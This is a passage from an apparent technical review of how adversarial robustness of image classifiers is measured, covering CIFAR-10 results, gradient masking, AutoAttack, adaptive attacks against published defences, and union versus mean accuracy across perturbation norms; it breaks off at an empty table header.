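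The table also shows roughly how much a unit error can distort a result. If an evaluator applied ε = 0.5 to images divided by 0.247, the real limit would be about 0.12. The standard network would appear to have about 61% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, but its true robust accuracy is below 10% at 0.4 and cannot be higher at 0.5.

Testing at a single ε can miss an improvement or a failure. Reddy and colleagues found that their retina-like sampling raised accuracy by up to about 30 points at ℓ∞ limits of 0.02 or less, but made no significant difference at larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, reaches 40.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 47.0% for PGD training. At 16/255, FreeAT gets 0% and PGD training 22.3%. The networks were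 probably trained separately for each limit, so these figures describe the training methods more than any one network, but the result at 8/255 does not indicate that FreeAT will fail at 16/255.

### Why accuracy should approach zero

No useful classifier is robust at a large enough ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so its accuracy under attack is at most 10% on the balanced test set. At a limit of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label.

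An attack is therefore failing if accuracy levels off well above 10% as ε grows. In the last column of the table, accuracy under PGD falls by only 2 points between ε = 1.0 and 1.25, to 30.2%. At ε = 1.25, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, reduces the same network's accuracy to 11.4%. At ε = 0.5, PGD is within a point of the best attack, so an evaluator who looked only at that value would have no reason to distrust it.

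Measured accuracy that rises with ε is another sign that the attack failed, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one. Evaluators can prevent such rises by counting an image as an error at every ε above the smallest one at which an attack succeeded. This gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy but hides the sign of failure, so the raw curve is worth checking first.

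### Does the correct label survive the attack?

Robust accuracy relies on the assumption that the original label is still correct for every image within the limit. Mądry and colleagues noted that some of their larger ℓ2 perturbations of handwritten digits could confuse a person. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, a limit at which many researchers call perturbations imperceptible.

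They first trained a very large WideResNet on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images from generative models. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the research team labelled each of these images and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unattacked versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

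The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming the people would also have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of that class. The other invalid images were ambiguous. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

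The study is good evidence that some labels stop being correct at 8/255, but the 90.46% figure is rough. People's accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they must have mislabelled roughly 11% of the clean versions too. The attack explains about 6.6 points of the 9.5-point human shortfall, and the rest comes from images that were already hard before the attack. The three participants also knew the purpose of the study.

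Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figure is not human robust accuracy either, because the attack targeted the network rather than people. An attack designed to fool people might fool them more often, while an attack on a less robust network might leave more images recognisable. They cite earlier work in which attacks on non-robust networks produced images that fooled people only when they had little time to look, while attacks on robust networks fooled people even without a time limit. The list of 727 invalid images therefore applies only to this network and attack.

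### The highest attainable score

A classifier that labelled every valid image correctly and every invalid one incorrectly would score 92.7% on these attacked images. To score 100%, it would have to answer "horse" for a picture in which people see something else. A realistic ceiling at ℓ∞ 8/255 is therefore probably around 90%, although three participants are too few to estimate it to within a few points.

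Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar number without any human data. They trained many networks of different sizes on synthetic data sets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the step size). This version assumes perfect synthetic images. As *N* and *D* grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and only *E* remains. The fitted value of *E* is 0.48. A second regression estimates accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which gives 89.8% accuracy at that loss.

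The close match with 90.46% is less impressive than it looks, because another fitted formula gave *E* = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. Both figures extend a trend far beyond the networks measured, and both refer to a PGD attack that typically gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. The two lines of evidence agree that the ceiling is below 100%, but not on its exact value. Reaching human performance by scaling up current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time.

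The best networks still score far enough below the ceiling for comparisons between them to be meaningful. The WideResNet got 26.3% of images wrong under attack, and invalid images accounted for only 7.3 percentage points of that.

### The best results so far

In RobustBench's April 2026 list, 73.71% still ranks first at ℓ∞ 8/255, but it is no longer the highest published figure. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in their detailed results table), with 95.76% clean accuracy. They used a vision transformer, which splits an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Their model is not on the RobustBench list, so the result rests on their own evaluation.

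Long training accounts for part of the transformer's high score. With 2,000 passes through the training data it reached 72.17%, and it needed 10,000 to reach the final figure. The WideResNet trained for about as long, on more and better synthetic images, so the transformer's lead of about 1.3 points is reasonable evidence that the architecture also helps.

The second entry on the RobustBench list has an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, higher than either. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the entry's accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's, and RobustBench ranks the entry by this lower figure.

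In ℓ2 with ε = 0.5, Wu and colleagues report 86.06% robust and 97.00% clean accuracy. The 11-point difference from their ℓ∞ result depends on the two conventional limits, so it doesn't show that networks resist ℓ2 attacks better in general. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 would give a much lower score. *VanillaBench* found that robust CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ 8/255 were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than directly matched standard networks. ℓ2 0.5 was the only one of its settings in which some robust networks were about as accurate on clean images as the standard reference.

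### Training in one norm, attacking in the other

In the ℓ2 curves above, the network trained in ℓ∞ did as well as the one trained in ℓ2. The two differ by at most 2.2 points at any ε above zero, about one standard error with 500 images. At these small training limits, robustness transferred almost completely from ℓ∞ to ℓ2.

Robustness from ℓ∞ training transferred less well to ℓ2 attacks at the standard limits. Croce, Rauber and Hein also tested the published CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ℓ∞ 8/255, on 100 images. Its accuracy was 85% on clean images, 53% at ℓ2 0.5 and 12% at ℓ2 1.25. The matching network without adversarial training fell to 7% at ℓ2 0.2, so ℓ∞ training clearly helped. But an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 from 2019 scored 69.24% at ℓ2 0.5 on an early RobustBench leaderboard. Training in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 probably lowered the Mądry network's accuracy at ℓ2 0.5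 by more than 10 points, although the architectures differ and the 53%, measured on only 100 images, has a standard error of 5 points.

Such transfer is hard to measure because gradient-based ℓ2 attacks can perform poorly on ℓ∞-trained networks. The clearest case is on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues reported that their ℓ∞-trained network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD even at ε = 4.5. Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked the same network without following the gradient of a loss. Many networks divide the image space into regions and act as a linear function inside each one. Their attack finds the nearest error within a region by solving a standard optimisation problem, then moves to a nearby region and repeats the search, keeping the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The table gives accuracy on 500 digits at ℓ2 ε = 2.0.

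| Training on MNIST | PGD, 10,000 starts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 53.6% | 3.2% |

Under PGD, the ℓ∞-trained network looks almost as robust as the ℓ2-trained one, but under the linear-region attack it is barely more robust than the standard network. So the early report of ℓ2 robustness at ε = 4.5 resulted from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed. The gap between attacks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the Carlini–Wagner attack did about as well as the linear-region attack on all three smaller networks.

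Attacks that limit how many pixels change can even reverse a ranking. *PDPGD* (2021) compares several such attacks on a standard network and an ℓ∞-trained one. The dataset is probably MNIST, since both networks have accuracies near 98% when one pixel changes. With five changed pixels, the strongest version of PGD leaves the standard network at 65.0% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one at 81.7%, while the best attack leaves them at 62.7% and 15.8%. Adversarial training in ℓ∞ had made the network far more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels, although it looked more robust under PGD.

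A comparison across norms is therefore only as reliable as its weakest attack. *Auto-ART* tests ten RobustBench models over ranges of ε in three norms and argues that this exposes hidden failures. The aim is sensible, but the paper uses PGD and its variants in ℓ∞ and two other attacks in ℓ2. One of those two is DeepFool, a fast attack that gave the highest, and so least accurate, estimate of robustness in 11 of the 15 tests that Croce, Rauber and Hein ran on their three smaller CIFAR-10 networks. If a model looks more robust in one norm, the evaluator needs to rule out a weaker attack as the reason.

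### Are norm limits a useful threat model?

Reddy and colleagues note that the usual norms do not necessarily match how similar images look to people, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should have to produce images that still fit their labels. The ℓ∞ limit allows the 727 invalid images but excludes many harmless changes. For example, the mildest contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C can change a pixel value by 20, more than twice the limit, and the picture is still easy to recognise.

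Defenders of norm limits can argue that a norm is exact and easy to check, unlike a judgement of whether an image is still valid. Any researcher can verify that a perturbation is within 8/255, and an attack can easily enforce that limit at every step. RobustBench also lists uses for robustness in these norms beyond security, including transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret. Its maintainers describe the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits as a starting point, chosen because researchers had studied them most.

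Both positions are compatible with using norm limits as a minimum test. If a small perturbation changes the predicted label but leaves the picture plainly recognisable, the network has made a real error, whether or not the norm matches human vision. The standard network in the ℓ2 curves loses more than half of its accuracy by ε = 0.2. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by less than 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The test is less informative when a network passes, because the result covers only one norm up to one ε, and an attacker outside a benchmark has no reason to stay within either.

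## When PGD misses perturbations that exist

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, because anyone can give the network the altered image and check the label. A failed attack may have missed one, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to show only one way past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that there is none.

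Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images proven to be classified correctly under every perturbation of the allowed size. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network trained in a way that made such proofs easier. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the proofs cover 32.24% of the test images, and AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, leaves 32.64% correct. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so only 40 of the 10,000 images are in doubt. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

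Most networks have no such lower limit. According to Croce and colleagues, certificates often understate robustness badly, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a proof from the votes, works on larger networks. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the certified perturbations are typically smaller than those people fail to notice. So for nearly every published robust accuracy, only the quality of the attack protects against an inflated figure.

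### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients don't help an attack although harmful perturbations exist. Saturated outputs are the simplest cause. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where *z*ᵢ is the network's score for class *i* and *p*ᵢ its probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − *p*ᵧ and all the other probabilities are close to zero. If the correct score leads by more than about 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero. PGD then gets a gradient of zeros, and the image never moves.

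Croce and Hein found nearly this in a network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%. Croce and Hein's APGD attack reduced it only to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with a targeted DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. An evaluator can detect saturation by counting the zeros in the gradient. Dividing all the scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 doesn't change any predicted label and often makes the gradient nonzero again.

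Some networks contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that record which levels it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The slope is zero between levels and undefined at the jumps, so ordinary PGD cannot use it to find perturbations. One sign of this problem is that perturbations computed on a different network work better than a direct attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its developers' direct attack, but only 67% when the perturbations came from another network.

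Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns an image close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the approximation can treat the two as equal. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many iterations.

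Randomness in the network makes PGD fail in a different way. A network that randomly resizes its input, or randomly switches off some of its neurons, has a different gradient on every run, so a PGD step that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. Classifying the same image several times and comparing the outputs reveals the randomness. The usual remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws before each step.

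A network can also have noisy gradients without any randomness. *k*-winners-take-all keeps only the *k* largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the loss jumps between neighbouring images, and its slope at one image is a poor guide to its slope at the next. An attack can average over nearby images instead of over random draws.

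The last mechanism is a loop inside the classifier, which some defences use to clean the image over many steps of an optimisation or a generative model. The gradient through the loop is the product of the slopes of all the steps. A hundred steps that each multiply the gradient by 0.9 shrink it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a hundred that each multiply it by 1.1 enlarge it almost 14,000 times. Storing every step also takes a lot of memory, so developers often attack a shortened or approximate version of the loop. An evaluator can test this version by checking whether perturbations that defeat it also defeat the full defence.

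RobustBench does not accept classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the developers had set for attackers.

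| Defence | Data set | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

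The paper that introduced the resizing defence dismissed an attack over many random draws as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT. They also found that thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less accurate under attack than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy without any encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

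The two defences that did not mask gradients were the adversarially trained network and a variant of it. The variant kept 15% accuracy under attack at about half the usual perturbation limit, but its paper had claimed only 16%.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
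- An attack with no size limit leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

These signs still expose faulty tests. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies attacks to ballot images, a ResNet-20 kept 16% accuracy even though the attack could change every pixel over its full range. But the absence of all five signs is only weak evidence that a test is sound. Researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it does not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues gave the same warning when they proposed the list.

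Their stronger recommendation was to use adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, to exploit its specific details, so a change to the defence calls for a new attack. Many researchers took up the idea, but attacking one's own defence turned out to be hard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more published defences even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation can't be automated.

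### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning and that every new defence should have to pass as a minimum. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, also with nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
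- Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes, looks only at the output scores and keeps a change if it helps.

The gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations per class, and Square Attack can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. The table shows the results of running each attack alone on five CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbation limit is 0.031 for the second and third networks and 8/255 for the others.

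| Network | Clean accuracy | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
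| Restricted hidden space | 89.2% | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

On the adversarially trained network in the first row, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. The other rows show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack. Cross-entropy almost completely fails on the networks of Atzmon and Pang, and FAB breaks no images on *k*-winners-take-all. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which makes it the weakest of the four on the first network but also means noisy gradients don't affect it, and it does best on *k*-winners-take-all. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. It stayed within 12 points of the best single attack on every network, whereas cross-entropy trailed by up to 89.

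The network with the restricted hidden space, whose training was meant to keep the internal features of different classes apart, had a claimed accuracy of 32.32%, which fell to 0.28%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than originally claimed for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant. For randomised networks, they averaged gradients over 20 draws and measured lower accuracy than claimed in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

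### Networks on which AutoAttack is also too optimistic

AutoAttack's figure is also only an upper limit on robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a *k*-winners-take-all network to 18.50%, far below the claimed 52.4% but still too high. Square Attack had found many errors that the gradient attacks missed, so Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same kind of activation.

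Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack reduces accuracy to more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reach. RobustBench marks two CIFAR-10 entries at ℓ∞ 8/255, *k*-winners-take-all and Stable Neural ODE, as possibly unreliable. Stable Neural ODE adds a block based on a differential equation to an existing adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. An evaluator then ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting perturbations on the modified one. Combined with AutoAttack, they lowered its accuracy to 64.20%. The original network has 66.56%, so the modified network scored almost 5 points higher under AutoAttack alone but more than 2 points lower once the transferred perturbations were included.

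The warning did not flag MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The accuracy of its top entry fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an adapted attack, APGD with BPDA. On a smaller network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. In both cases, a reader who saw only the AutoAttack results would have concluded that MeanSparse improves robustness by at least one percentage point.

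Even with usable gradients, an attack can fail because it optimises the wrong objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that gives each of the ten classes a second, "dummy" output. Training steers attacked images towards the dummy output of their own class. At test time, the classifier maps dummy outputs back to their real classes, so an attacked cat image classified as "dummy cat" still counts as a cat.

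Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. An ordinary attack is designed to push the cat score below the highest other score. It might reach 3 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 3 for dog, which meets that objective but leaves the label as cat. To succeed, an attack has to raise the dog score above both cat scores. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that lowers both cat scores at once, with weights that shift between them during the attack. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the measured accuracy of a leading defence of this kind was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the attack using this loss.

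### Six automatic checks

Even if nobody can automate adaptive attacks, a program can detect that an attack has gone wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six ways an attack can fail and a check for each.

| Failure | Automatic check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | At 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | EOT |
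| Software returns the wrong image | The last image fails, although an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Attack stops too early | The best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten iterations | More iterations or another step size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified network but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
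| Attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The third failure is a programming error rather than a property of the network. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four Python libraries researchers used most.

They re-evaluated seven defences on 100 images each. In the original tests, accuracy under attack ranged from 32% to 95%, and every test triggered at least one check. After they fixed the problems the checks had identified in the tests, no defence kept more than 9% accuracy. Two sound evaluations triggered none of the checks. One was of a standard network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, and the other was of an adversarially trained network, which had 48%.

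The same experiments show that neither of APGD's usual losses is reliable on its own. Against defensive distillation, which saturates the outputs, accuracy under APGD was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Against a defence that rejects suspicious images, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. An evaluator who chose a loss because it worked on one defence could greatly overestimate the robustness of another.

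The sixth check is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published robust networks, and on every one, an attack without a size limit failed on at least two of ten images. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But one of the networks, which Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019, failed the check on up to four images, and RobustBench's April 2026 list still gives AutoAttack's 59.53% as its best known accuracy. An unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image even if a search within 8/255 would not get stuck. The check seems more useful for prompting a closer look than for showing that a published number is wrong. Pintor and colleagues also state that passing all six checks does not rule out a stronger attack.

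### Cleaning images with a generative model

Purification defences combine several of these problems. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into pictures in many small steps. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, higher than the best adversarially trained networks of 2021, but they had attacked it with approximate gradients because exact ones needed too much memory.

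Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute exact gradients using less memory but more time. Their program saves only the image after each cleaning step. It then works backwards through the saved images, recomputing one step at a time, and multiplies the slopes together to get the gradient. The memory needed for the gradient calculation therefore does not grow with the number of steps. The table gives their results for three purifiers, the first of which is the same type as DiffPure. The last two columns differ in whether the classifier labels one cleaned copy of each image or averages its output over 50 copies.

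| Purifier | Clean accuracy, 50 copies | Earlier published accuracy under attack | Exact gradients, 1 copy | Exact gradients, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.3% | 70.6%, later 46.9% | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.9% | 54.7% | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based model | 85.7% | – | 7.8% | 6.1% |

Averaging over more copies raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack. With a single copy, random variation makes the classifier misclassify some clean images and correctly classify some attacked ones.

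Luck can also make an attack on a random defence look too strong, which cannot happen with a deterministic network. Suppose a purifier mislabels an image 5% of the time purely because of its own randomness. An evaluator who checks the label after each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first error has a 99.4% chance of counting that image as broken. A single wrong label therefore doesn't prove that the attack worked. Du and colleagues save the attacked images and classify them again with fresh randomness. For the attack behind the published accuracy of 46.9%, this procedure raised accuracy to 55.5% with one copy and 61.6% with 50.

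The percentages are consistent with a sample of 510 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to show that the original 70.6% was far too high. *Auto-ART* cites separate work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests of diffusion purification had used incorrect gradients. Diffusion purification still offers some protection, while the energy-based purifier offers almost none. The diffusion purifier's score of around 43% is close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network, and it has higher clean accuracy and uses a classifier that had no adversarial training.

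### Is a fixed attack enough for ranking ordinary networks?

Designing a separate adaptive attack for each of ten adversarially trained networks may be unnecessary if the goal is only to rank them. If a simple attack overstates every network's robustness by a similar amount, the ranking is still right.

Croce and Hein's results support this for the ten networks with the highest AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. APGD with cross-entropy overstates their accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points, but it ranks them in the same order as AutoAttack except for two neighbours that are 0.1 points apart. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* provides more recent support. On the newly trained networks, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that APGD had missed. A second suite of strong attacks gave those networks and two competing methods accuracies of 50.44%, 50.11% and 49.93%. Each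 is within 0.1 points of the corresponding AutoAttack result, and the order is the same.

For 16 of the 99 entries in RobustBench's April 2026 list, another evaluation found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack did. Eleven of these are adversarially trained networks without unusual components, and their accuracy was at most 0.13 points lower. The other five are *k*-winners-take-all, Stable Neural ODE, the two MeanSparse networks and a method that mixes the outputs of two networks, and their accuracy was 0.4 to 11.1 points lower. For many of the remaining 83 entries, nobody may have tried anything stronger than AutoAttack.

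The objection holds only if the evaluator already knows which networks are ordinary. The ten networks above are the ones that scored highest under AutoAttack, so they don't include networks that a weaker attack overrates. Among all 25 networks that Croce and Hein tested at that limit, cross-entropy APGD would rank the network of Pang and colleagues first, at 89.5%, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero. Accuracies claimed in separate papers are just as unreliable. The two networks with the highest claimed accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Both had used some form of adversarial training, so adversarial training alone doesn't make a network safe to rank with PGD.

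Smaller drops in accuracy can also change how models rank. Two ordinary networks had reported robust accuracies of 58% and 56.3%, but under AutoAttack these fell to 53.4% and 56.0%. Their developers had used attacks of different strength, and using the same attack on both would have avoided the reversal.

Close agreement between PGD and AutoAttack is good evidence that a network does not have saturated outputs or very noisy gradients, but it is no evidence that both attacks optimize the right objective. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, a dummy-class network kept 60.6% accuracy under PGD and 56.8% under AutoAttack, a gap that would look normal for an adversarially trained network. Their own attack reduced its accuracy to 26.4%.

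A fixed attack is therefore enough when the networks differ only in size, training images or training schedule, and the same attack runs on all of them. If a method changes how the network computes its answer, AutoAttack gives only a first estimate. The next test can be simple. When the method modifies an existing robust network, the evaluator can attack the original and try the resulting perturbations on the modified version. This was enough to overturn the result for Stable Neural ODE.

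## Averaging over attacks, restarts and classes

Even when every attack is strong, an evaluator has to combine results from different norms, random restarts and classes. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack and 60 under an ℓ2 attack. Its mean accuracy is 60% regardless of which images fail under each attack. But an attacker who can use either attack breaks 40 images if the same ones fail under both, and 80 if no image fails under both.

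### Union accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of images that survive every attack in a stated set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define it and the mean as error rates. In terms of accuracy, for *n* sets of allowed perturbations *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, their definitions are

$$A_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S_i}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],\qquad A_{\text{union}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

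Union accuracy is named for the union of the perturbation sets, since the attacker can choose a perturbation from any of them. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy under a single attack, because the attacker could use that attack on every image.

Tramèr and Boneh write that the mean shows the trade-off between attacks most clearly but is not the best measure for security. An attacker with access to the network can try both attacks on an image and keep whichever works. The mean corresponds to an attacker who tries only one attack, chosen at random, on each image.

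### Means and unions on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh combined ℓ∞ attacks with attacks in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Under their ℓ1 limit of 2000/255, an attacker can change about eight pixel values over their full range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 each on the 0 to 255 scale. They attacked 1,000 test images with ℓ∞ PGD and three ℓ1 attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Each mean below is calculated from the two accuracies before it.

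| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ1, 2000/255 | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 43.7% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 59.8% | 53.1% |
| Both attacks | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| Worse attack for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 44.9% and 60.0% for the first two means.)

The ℓ∞-trained network's mean of 43.7% is more than twice its union accuracy, the share of images that survive both attacks. The last network's mean is only 3 points above its union accuracy, because its two accuracies are similar and mostly the same images survive. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that most images are robust either to every attack or to none. If one network could match each single-attack network on the attack it was trained against, and the same images survived both attacks, its union accuracy would be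 66.2%, so defending against both still lowers union accuracy by about 5 points.

A second experiment paired ℓ∞ attacks with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had a mean accuracy of 41.3%, compared with 40.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network. But the first network misclassified every image under ℓ∞ PGD, so its union accuracy was zero, compared with 8.7% for the second. Choosing by mean accuracy would therefore select the network that ℓ∞ PGD can fool on every image.

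*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* covers three norms. Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter ran 15 attacks on a ResNet-18, most with ten restarts, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. Their training method, multi steepest descent, tries a step in each norm at every attack iteration and keeps the step that raises the loss most. The means are again calculated.

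| Training | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
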